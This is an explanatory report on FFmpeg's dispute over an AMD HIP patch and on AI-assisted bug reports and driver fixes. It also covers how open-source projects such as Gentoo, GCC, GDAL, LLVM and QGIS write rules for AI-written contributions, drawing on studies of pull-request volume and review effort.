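Xiao's description of the filter, in FFmpeg's log of changes, includes two commands that run it on a video, so a reviewer with suitable hardware could try it straight away, unlike the HIP patch. Four days later, FFmpeg accepted a follow-up from him that changed the names of the filter's options to match `yadif` and `w3fdif`. He had originally named them after the options of a similar filter for VA-API. The filter and the follow-up were both in time for version 8.1.

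His patch of 21 March came closer to the purpose of HIP. It let FFmpeg's PyTorch code for neural-network filters run on Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA and on AMD's through ROCm, AMD's collection of GPU-computing software, which includes HIP. PyTorch takes the same commands for both, so FFmpeg needed only one piece of code, and people with AMD cards also type `device=cuda`. FFmpeg could thus use ROCm indirectly, without adding a compiler to its build system or maintaining a second set of filters. Guo Yejun, an Intel developer, reviewed the patch.

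The day before, FFmpeg had accepted a small fix from Xiao for the code that uses TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. That code referred to a setting as `ctx->options.async`, which did not exist, instead of `ctx->async`. Anyone building FFmpeg with TensorFlow would presumably have got a compiler error. The HIP loader had a similar fault, and an ordinary build would have skipped the faulty code in both cases. The TensorFlow mistake, however, was in FFmpeg's official version, where the project's own reviewers had missed it.

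Xiao does not appear to have submitted a revised HIP patch. The log of filter changes contains no HIP support up to 24 March. Version 9.1 came out in November, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Megjelent az FFmpeg 9.1 „Gauss” verziója* (2026), a Hungarian news report, lists new features for Vulkan, CUDA and AMF but none for HIP. It could easily have left out a build option, but it would probably have mentioned a set of HIP filters.

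Version 9.1 did include another filter that only works with AMD's software, `vqe_amf`, which gives users AMF's functions for improving the picture. FFmpeg was therefore still willing to accept code for one company's interface. A new Vulkan filter, `fruc_vulkan`, is also limited to one company's hardware. It creates extra frames to make motion smoother, and it needs an Nvidia card with an Nvidia extension to Vulkan. Whether Vulkan makes a vendor's interface unnecessary depends on the function.

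Other developers also continued to fix AMF code. On 11 March FFmpeg accepted a change to how `vpp_amf` handles high-dynamic-range video. Timo Rothenpieler fixed the filter the same day so that it would build on systems other than Windows, and two days later James Almer corrected where it looked for information about the video's dynamic range.

A mistake in the CUDA version of `bwdif`, another deinterlacing filter, lasted much longer. In June, Philip Langdale compared that version with the Vulkan one and found "a couple of typos". His pull request, in FFmpeg's mailing-list archive, corrects a line that counted one neighbouring pixel twice and left out another. Langdale thought the typos probably explained small differences in output that developers had noticed before.

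A HIP copy of that filter would have had the same typos, but Langdale found them only because FFmpeg had a second version to compare it with.

### FFmpeg's rule on AI-written patches

FFmpeg wrote no rule on AI in the months after the dispute. On 22 February, Michael Niedermayer updated the project's short notice to contributors, FFmpeg's *CONTRIBUTING.md* (2026), but only to add Forgejo as a place to send patches. The full developer documentation of 13 April has no clause on AI. The text from the project's form left in Langdale's June pull request has instructions to explain the change briefly and attach any new test samples, but no question about AI.

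No later vote or decision on AI patches has come to light. As far as is publicly known, FFmpeg contributors may use an LLM and don't have to disclose it.

The general rules still cover some of the risks. FFmpeg's checklist asks contributors to sign off their patches with a line certifying that they have the right to submit the code. This makes contributors responsible for the copyright problem that Alexander Strasser raised in the 2025 debate. The checklist also asks for an example that lets reviewers verify a new feature easily. Xiao signed off the HIP patch, but he could not have given such an example without a filter. An LLM-written filter with a working sample command would have met this requirement better than a handwritten patch with no sample command.

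FFmpeg is more explicit about security reports. By June its security page asked for an easy-to-use test case and ruled out automated submissions, according to the text in *web/security* (Niedermayer, 2026). The page does not ban using AI to find bugs, so someone who finds a bug with an LLM, confirms it and sends FFmpeg a file that triggers it would seem to comply. The rule targets people who set up a bug-finding tool to submit reports automatically and leave the developers to sort through them.

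### Anthropic's bug reports and fixes

FFmpeg's account on X welcomed some AI-assisted work in April, just after the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws in important software. The project's partners include Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised $100 million in computing credits and donations. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for fixing a 16-year-old bug. The account said that many companies talk about supporting open source but rarely send code, and that Anthropic had sent "real patches".

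One user asked why FFmpeg wasn't angry about "AI sloppy pull requests" this time. The reason may be that Anthropic had sent fixes, which PiunikaWeb credited to the model. In its 2025 dispute with Google, FFmpeg had complained that a rich company reported a minor bug without fixing it. Ten weeks after the post about AMD, FFmpeg publicly praised patches that an AI had at least helped to produce, so it did not object to all AI-assisted code.

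Neither FFmpeg nor Kieran Kunhya appears to have announced a change in who runs the account, and the friendlier tone does not mean that there was one.

Anthropic has people check Claude's findings before they reach a project. Outside security firms help to sort and confirm them, Anthropic (2026) explains, and the reports that go to maintainers have had a human review. The published records also show how serious Claude and the outside firm each thought a flaw was. Three of the records for FFmpeg concern faults in how it uses memory:

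- A video file of 336 bytes could make FFmpeg read one byte before the start of the memory holding a subtitle. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026), Claude rated this critical and the security firm rated it medium.
- An 83-byte piece of video in the Dirac format could make the decoder write thousands of zeros past the end of its memory. Claude rated this critical and the firm rated it high, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026).
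- A damaged audio stream in a format called ON2AVC could also make FFmpeg write outside its memory. Both rated this one high in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026).

The firms lowered two of Claude's three ratings. The largest reduction was for the subtitle bug, which makes sense because reading a single stray byte usually gives an attacker much less than overwriting memory. Even when the AI has found a real fault, checking the rating saves time for volunteers who must decide which bugs to fix first.

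Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) concerns a bug that needed only a very small fix. The decoder for a type of PlayStation audio could read past the end of its data, and the fix was to check at the start whether the size of each audio block divides evenly by the number of channels. With two channels, for example, a 33-byte block fails the check. A reviewer can understand such a fix in a few minutes and test it by playing the damaged file again. The record has no analysis of the underlying cause, so somebody had to work that out before writing the fix.

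By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and others may have received their reports only recently. Even so, finding flaws with AI seems much easier than getting them fixed. In a progress report on Glasswing, Anthropic said it was holding back details of many flaws until users had time to install the fixes.

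### Repairs for old AMD graphics chips

AMD's R600 family of GPUs dates from 2007, and the company stopped supporting it long ago. Volunteers have kept the chips working on Linux, and in 2026 some of the volunteers used AI in that work.

In June, Klotz (2026) reported in *Linux developers are using AI vibe coding to keep vintage AMD GPUs* that developers had used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to clean up the R600 driver, which serves Radeon cards from the HD 2000 to the HD 6000 series. "Vibe coding", the headline's term, usually means describing a program to an LLM and accepting the code with little or no reading, but a headline is poor evidence of how carefully the developers worked. Their use of Copilot was public, but this does not establish who tested the changes or on which cards.

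A clean-up is meant to make code easier to maintain without changing what it does. This gave the developers a clear standard to test against, because the cards should draw the same pictures afterwards. But few people still have all of these old cards, so a clean-up could break one model without anyone noticing for months.

The other case involved Ted Bullock's old iMac, which had an RV610 chip, one of the R600 family. The frames were corrupted when the GPU was drawing while its video decoder read compressed video from the computer's main memory. According to 凤凰网's *AI立功！OpenAI Codex修好20年前的Radeon R600显卡Bug* (2026), a Chinese news report, the frames were normal again once the decoder's input was in the graphics card's own memory.

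Bullock's patch keeps the decoder's buffers there permanently. Bullock, a volunteer, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to help investigate the fault, test the fix and write the patch. AMD no longer looked after the hardware, but it then included the patch in a pull request containing a batch of driver changes for version 7.5 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Bullock's test was good because it changed the suspected cause and produced a visible difference on a real computer. But it does not show why the chip had trouble reading from main memory, so the patch may avoid the fault without fixing its cause. The patch also covers the RV620, RV630, RV635 and RV670. It probably works on them too, because they share the RV610's decoding method and firmware (the software that runs on the chip itself), but 凤凰网 mentions a test only on Bullock's iMac.

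### How these cases compare with the HIP patch

Bullock's use of Codex was public by the time AMD's pull request made the news. Xiao neither admitted nor clearly denied using AI for the HIP patch.

The two patches differ more clearly in their evidence of testing. Bullock could cite a picture that was broken before his change and normal after it. Xiao's description of the HIP patch includes detailed instructions for building FFmpeg but no test results.

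The changes also differed in how much reviewers had to take on. The HIP patch added 745 lines, a new compiler and an interface that FFmpeg would have had to maintain. Bullock's fix had a much narrower purpose, moving some data to a different place in a driver already in Linux, but its size in lines is unclear. The Copilot clean-up also dealt with existing code, though a clean-up can still touch many lines.

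Anyone who encountered the same fault could see the need for Bullock's fix, and owners of those chips had no newer driver from AMD. FFmpeg, by contrast, already had Vulkan as an alternative to HIP.

AMD does not appear to have published rules on AI-written code, for patches it receives or for those its staff send to other projects. Its handling of Bullock's patch suggests that its Linux driver maintainers do not reject code just because an LLM helped to write it. They may work under different expectations from the AMD team that writes code for FFmpeg.

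These few cases cannot show how often AI-assisted patches are good. Journalists wrote about the HIP patch because of a public quarrel, and about Bullock's because an AI had helped revive a chip almost 20 years old. A Codex patch that AMD quietly turned down would probably not have made the news, and nobody can count the patches written with undisclosed LLM help. The HIP patch and Bullock's fix also differed in testing, scope and need, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosing his use of Codex helped Bullock get his patch accepted.

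## How other open-source projects treated AI-written patches

FFmpeg's rules did not mention AI, but other projects wrote rules about it, several of them after a run of patches that took more of their reviewers' time than they seemed worth. An LLM can produce a patch in minutes, but a maintainer still has to understand it before accepting it and look after the code afterward.

### Why more patches can mean fewer improvements

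Suppose a project receives 10 patches a week, six of them good. Each takes two hours to review, and the reviewers have 20 hours a week between them, so they read all 10 and the project gains six improvements.

LLMs then raise the number to 30 patches a week, nine of them good. Reviewing them all would take 60 hours, but the reviewers still have only 20 hours, so they read 10 patches and leave the other 20 for later. If they review patches in the order they arrive, about three of those 10 will be good. People are now writing more good patches than before, but the project accepts half as many. After four weeks, 80 patches are waiting.

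A quick first look would help. Spending 10 minutes on each of the 30 patches would take the reviewers five hours. If they could reject 15 of the 21 bad patches in that time, 15 patches would remain, nine of them good. The reviewers' other 15 hours would be enough for seven or eight full reviews, and the project would gain four or five improvements. Many rules on AI try to make the first look quicker or have contributors do some of the checking before they submit.

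The example assumes that patches get worse on average as well as more numerous. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), a study of 209 projects' policies, explains why they might. Writing a patch used to take enough effort that many people never finished one, so the patches that arrived came from people who cared. Even a weak patch could be worth a reviewer's time, because its author might become a regular contributor. A message from Tim in *Floating an idea* quotes a reviewer for the mapping program QGIS, who had found reviewing more tiring than coding even before LLMs but accepted it because the contributor had worked hard too, whereas now "the reviewer is mostly the only one that sweats."

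Baston (2026), in *RFC111 AI/LLM tool policy*, made a related point about GDAL, a library that many programs use to read and write map data. Baston reviews patches to improve GDAL and to train people who may one day maintain it, and considers the training far more important. On this view, a good AI-written patch can be worth less to a project than an equally good handwritten one, because reviewing a vibe-coded patch at best improves the code.

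### What studies of pull requests have measured

The increase in real projects has been much smaller than in the example. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.2 million pull requests to 294 widely used projects. (A DDoS attack floods a server with requests until it can't serve anyone.) The paper fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, used it to predict 2025, and compared the prediction with the actual figures.

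| Contributors | Pull requests in 2025, compared with the prediction | Share accepted, compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.8% more | 1.1% lower |
| People who contributed once | 5.8% more | 18.2% lower |
| People who contributed more than once | 6.9% more | 3.5% lower |

Across all 294 projects, the increase was about 520 pull requests a week, or fewer than two per project on average. Some projects had much larger increases. Kibana, a program for displaying data, went from 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

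Acceptance fell most for one-time contributors. By the model's estimate, projects would normally have accepted about half of their pull requests, but in 2025 they accepted about two in five. These people sent only about 25 of the extra pull requests each week. Nearly all the rest came from people who contributed more than once, so a project that guards only against newcomers would miss most of the increase. The AMD developer, who had three changes accepted in the weeks before his HIP patch, would count as a repeat contributor.

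The study had no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI, so anything else that changed in 2025 could have contributed to the results. As a check, Afroz and colleagues pretended the change had come a year earlier and found no false effect for pull requests. The smaller percentages still deserve some caution. The overall fall in acceptance is smaller than the fall in either group, which is odd because everyone belongs to one of them. This is probably because the study made a separate prediction for each row.

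Afroz and colleagues did not try to identify AI-written code, so their figures include people who used an LLM without telling anyone and don't distinguish them from people who didn't use one.

The AIDev dataset collects pull requests made with coding agents, LLM-based programs such as Codex and Copilot that can edit files and submit the result. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), the part that covers better-known GitHub projects has 33,596 agent-written pull requests to 2,807 projects. The dataset doesn't record whether the agent worked alone or a person directed it. It also wouldn't include code that someone copied from a chatbot and submitted under their own name.

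*On Autopilot?* (2026) compares AIDev's pull requests with others from the same projects, which it labels "Human-only". Someone who used an LLM without disclosing it would probably end up in the "Human-only" group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. AMD's patch carried no AI label, so a dataset built this way would have counted it as human work even if AI wrote it.

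*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev to study who reviews agents' code. Most of the AI-generated pull requests got no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. People who took part often gave the agent instructions instead of assessing the code themselves. A high acceptance rate for agents' pull requests would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had checked them.

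Human reviews of AI code seem to take somewhat longer. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. If time rises in proportion to rounds, a two-hour review would take about two and a quarter hours. That matters less than a tripling of patches would, but rounds are only a rough measure of time, since one may involve a single question and another a day's work.

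Reviewers can't easily tell in advance which patches will take a lot of work. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) tried to predict how many comments a pull request would get and how long it would take to be accepted, based on what is known when it opens, such as its description and size. The predictions were only modestly successful, apparently because so much depends on who is free to review and how the project works.

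Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. Few of the answers amounted to refusing AI-written code on principle. Respondents were willing to review it if it was limited in scope, came with reasons and evidence of testing, and was submitted by someone who would answer comments and maintain the code later. These answers describe what people say they would do, and tired volunteers with many patches to review may be less patient.

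### Bans

The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI contributions early. In *AI policy approved*, Górny (2024) announced that its council had voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid "any content that has been created with the assistance of" AI language tools. The wording is broad enough to cover a contribution with a single line from an LLM. heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* reported that Górny's reasons were copyright, quality and ethics, including AI's energy use and its effects on workers. The council can reconsider the ban if someone makes the case for a tool without these problems.

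The compiler project GCC has a narrower ban. Its *AI Policy* declines LLM-generated content when there is enough of it to be "legally significant". Maintainers may accept smaller contributions if they are clearly marked, and may accept LLM-written tests of any size. Contributors can also use LLMs to look for bugs or help review patches, as long as the output does not go into GCC. The project plans to review the policy by the start of 2027.

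GDAL's current rule is close to a ban, but its first version was milder. GDAL's *RFC 111*, the proposal behind the rule, dates from February 2026 and lists nine votes in favour from the project's steering committee. On 6 May, Rouault (2026) suggested in *RFC111 AI/LLM tool policy* revising it to "drastically limit" LLM use, citing the project's experience so far. GDAL revised the rule on 18 May. Its *LLM tool policy* requires a person to be the main author of every contribution and allows LLMs only to complete code as someone types or to make repetitive changes that an ordinary program could make. The policy bans vibe-coded patches and patches submitted by agents.

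The game engine Godot said it already bans people automatically from its GitHub repository for vibe coding or using autonomous agents, and that it planned to require humans to write all code except for "menial things" such as code completion (Godot, 2026).

Reviewers can enforce a ban on AI-written patches when a contributor admits to using AI or an agent submits the patch under its own name. Otherwise, the project depends on contributors telling the truth. A participant in the QGIS discussion *"Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions* doubted that a "no AI" policy could work in practice, because people would lie. Butler (2026, *RFC111 AI/LLM tool policy*), who helped write GDAL's stricter text, was also sceptical about its details, expecting LLM code to become less and less obvious.

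Some projects let reviewers act on suspicion. *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, a draft for the 3D graphics program Blender, would let them close a pull request without review if they strongly suspect it breaks the rules. This saves time but sometimes turns away an honest person. GDAL's policy treats very wordy code or text as a sign of an LLM unless the contributor has labelled it, and lets maintainers ignore or close the submission. This is easier to defend, since anyone can see that a patch is too long, and extra code is extra work to maintain whoever wrote it.

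Gentoo's rule would have had little effect on AMD's patch, because FFmpeg could only have guessed whether the developer had used an LLM. GDAL's rule could have ended the matter sooner, because the patch's repeated build instructions could reasonably count as "high verbosity". But under that rule, FFmpeg would also have been treating the developer as an AI user on weak evidence.

### Permission with a responsible person

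LLVM, a compiler project like GCC, lets contributors use any tool they like. In 2025 its policy required little more than the right to license the code. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* says that "nuisance contributions" made with LLMs increased during that year. LLVM replaced the older policy with its *AI Tool Use Policy*, under which contributors must read and review everything an LLM has written before asking anyone else to review it. Contributors are considered the authors, are accountable for all of it, and should be able to answer questions about it.

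Under LLVM's policy, any contribution should be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. LLVM calls a patch that fails this test "extractive". A maintainer who thinks a patch breaks the policy can paste in a prepared reply asking the contributor to justify it. If the patch doesn't improve, maintainers can label it extractive, so that others know not to spend time on it, and ask moderators to lock the discussion. LLVM admits that nobody can objectively weigh a patch's value against the effort it takes, and leaves the decision to the maintainers.

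LLVM gives an example of a patch that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler change preserves what programs do. Such a proof is useful even if the reviewer doesn't trust the author, and it leaves the reviewer less work.

The policy also forbids using AI to fix "good first issues", which are easy problems LLVM marks so that newcomers can learn by fixing them. An LLM could probably fix them all in an afternoon, but LLVM would lose the exercises it uses to train contributors.

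The *LLM/"AI" Development Policy* of Jellyfin, a project that makes software for streaming your own films and music, is more specific about what reviewers should look for. The code has to build and run, and contributors have to test the feature they changed. They must also remove "excessive unhelpful comments" and explain the change in their own words. Jellyfin doesn't accept LLM-written text in discussions, except for translations. Reviewers may reject any pull request that is too large or complicated to review reasonably, whether or not the contributor used AI.

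Projects can enforce much of this. A reviewer can build the code, run the tests, count the unrelated changes and ask the contributor why a line is there. But the reviewer can't see whether the contributor read the patch before sending it, and the contributor can have an LLM write the answers too. Jellyfin's ban on LLM text in discussions addresses that last problem, but it also relies on honesty. Unlike a full ban, these rules still let a project reject a bad patch when it can't detect a lie.

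AMD's patch would have failed Jellyfin's rule regardless of whether AI wrote it, because its loader could not compile and it contained no video feature to test. To address the other objection, reviewers could have used LLVM's prepared reply to ask why the patch was valuable enough to review. The AMD developer would then have had to explain what HIP offered that Vulkan did not. If he had a good answer, FFmpeg could have asked for working code and a filter to go with it.

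These rules bind the contributor, but FFmpeg addressed its complaint to AMD. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) argues that companies that depend on an open-source project should require their developers to follow its rules. A project can't enforce such a requirement, but AMD could, for instance by having a colleague compile each new file before the developer submits the patch.

### Disclosure

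Some projects also ask contributors to disclose AI use, whether or not they restrict it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) looked at the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, a rough measure of popularity, and found 118 with AI policies, 60 of which required disclosure. GitHub's Spec Kit requires contributors to disclose any AI help, Electron only encourages disclosure, and the database project ClickHouse tells contributors that they don't have to disclose it.

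Contributors often disclose AI use by adding a line to the description stored with the change, such as "Assisted-by:" and the name of the tool. LLVM and GCC both use that wording. LLVM says it wants the labels to help with reviews and isn't trying to track which parts of its code came from an LLM.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) describes disclosure of AI use as a way for reviewers to decide how closely to examine a patch. Disclosure gives contributors a little extra paperwork and the worry that reviewers will treat them differently. They will stop disclosing if it only makes reviewers suspicious.

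An AI-use label is a poor guide to a patch's quality. QGIS's pull request form has a box for contributors to tick if they used AI. In *Floating an idea*, Matthias described seeing someone tick it because GitHub Copilot had suggested the commit message, and warned that a ticked box did not show whether a patch was careless. Even if reviewers require contributors to fill in the form, they can't ensure that the answers are truthful.

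Policies may still change behaviour. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues that found more disclosure and fuller review discussions in projects with an explicit AI policy. This doesn't prove that the policies were the cause, because the projects that write policies may already have been discussing patches carefully.

A form with this question would have been useful to FFmpeg in January, although the loader would still have been broken. If the AMD developer had answered that an LLM wrote the header files, Zhao could have asked how he had tested them. An answer that he wrote everything himself would have given FFmpeg less reason to mention AI on X.

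### How QGIS changed its mind

QGIS first tried allowing AI-written patches. On 30 January 2026, as the press was picking up the AMD story, Even Rouault wrote that vibe-coded pull requests were starting to reach QGIS and suggested copying LLVM's policy. He didn't expect a policy to stop these pull requests, but he thought it would give developers something to show the people who sent them. Alexander Strasser had seen the same benefit in a written policy for FFmpeg. In *Call for vote on QEP 408*, Rouault (2026) asked the project on 17 February to vote on the text, and the policy was in force by the end of March.

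On 31 March, Dawson (2026), in *Floating an idea*, suggested banning AI contributions to QGIS from anyone who was not a core developer. He had tested several tools and found their results unreliable without a thorough understanding of the whole program. People use QGIS on projects where mistakes can cost millions of dollars or endanger lives. He thought it would be a "ridiculously huge burden" for reviewers to work out which contributors had checked their AI code.

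Some evidence supports judging contributors by experience. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 22,953 pull requests in AIDev. But Dawson's rule would have depended on outsiders admitting that they had used AI. It would also have turned away skilled outsiders who admitted it, while letting a core developer submit careless AI code.

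Dawson proposed a different plan on 22 June, after a conflict over AI in PostGIS, which adds map data to a database. *Tightening AI submission policy?* (Dawson, 2026) proposed adopting GDAL's near-ban and a sentence from Godot's rules: "Contribute only what you understand."

Troxel (2026) supported the stricter rule in the same thread, after spending an hour with several others on a vibe-coded patch to another project. The patch came with vague explanations and unrelated changes, and they eventually decided it was wrong. Troxel did not object to people using an LLM to understand a problem and then writing the fix themselves.

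Cabieces (2026) also favoured tightening the rule but disliked GDAL's list of permitted uses, because it left out asking a chatbot technical questions. Cabieces preferred a few principles, such as not vibe-coding and understanding every line. Dawson agreed that contributors should still be allowed to ask chatbots technical questions, since web searches had become nearly useless for finding answers. Sutton (2026) asked whether the rule would cover the project's websites, where his team used LLMs a lot. Dawson thought it would apply only to the main program.

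The thread seems to have stopped there, on 25 June. The stricter rule apparently never went to a vote, which would leave the February rule in place. A week later, *Using AI in OSGeo projects* (Ticheler, 2026) reported on a meeting of 25 to 30 people from open-source mapping projects. They agreed that a few core reviewers faced a growing backlog of long, poorly explained AI pull requests, but they disagreed widely on what to do, and some favored blocking AI contributions completely.

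### When AI helps the maintainers

Praliaskouski (2026), in *RFC111 AI/LLM tool policy*, opposed GDAL's stricter rule from the point of view of "someone who vibe codes". Years earlier, Praliaskouski had learned C to fix annoying faults in PostGIS, and ended up on the project's steering committee. Many other people were annoyed by the faults but lacked the skills to fix them. LLMs had since helped Praliaskouski repair problems in various other software. A project that bans LLM-assisted patches loses fixes like these, some of which its maintainers then have to write themselves.

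AI can also take over parts of the review. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which developers at Google used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments. This shows that the method works in daily use, but it mostly saves work for the patch's author, who no longer has to make the edit. The reviewer still has to find the fault and read the correction.

LLVM has approved one bot that uses LLMs to help maintain the files for one of its build systems, which saves people repetitive work. LLVM does not allow review tools to post comments unless a person has checked them. An automatic reviewer that raises doubtful objections would give both the contributor and the maintainer more to read.

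In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 48% of 229 open-source practitioners said they were likely to use AI reviewers as a first filter, while 39% said they were unlikely to. Tightening ordinary automated tests was more popular, at 73%. A test that compiled every new header would have caught AMD's broken loader.

In the example with 30 patches a week, AI would have to cut the average review from two hours to 40 minutes for reviewers to check every patch in 20 hours. A much smaller saving could still be worthwhile. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* suggests that projects measure whether AI assistance helps and count the useful contributions it wrongly rejects. Suppose an AI filter rejects 15 of the 21 bad patches and three of the nine good ones. The reviewers then have time for 10 of the remaining 12, and about five of those will be good. That is slightly better than they managed with their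 own quick look, but the three people whose good patches the filter rejected may not send any more.
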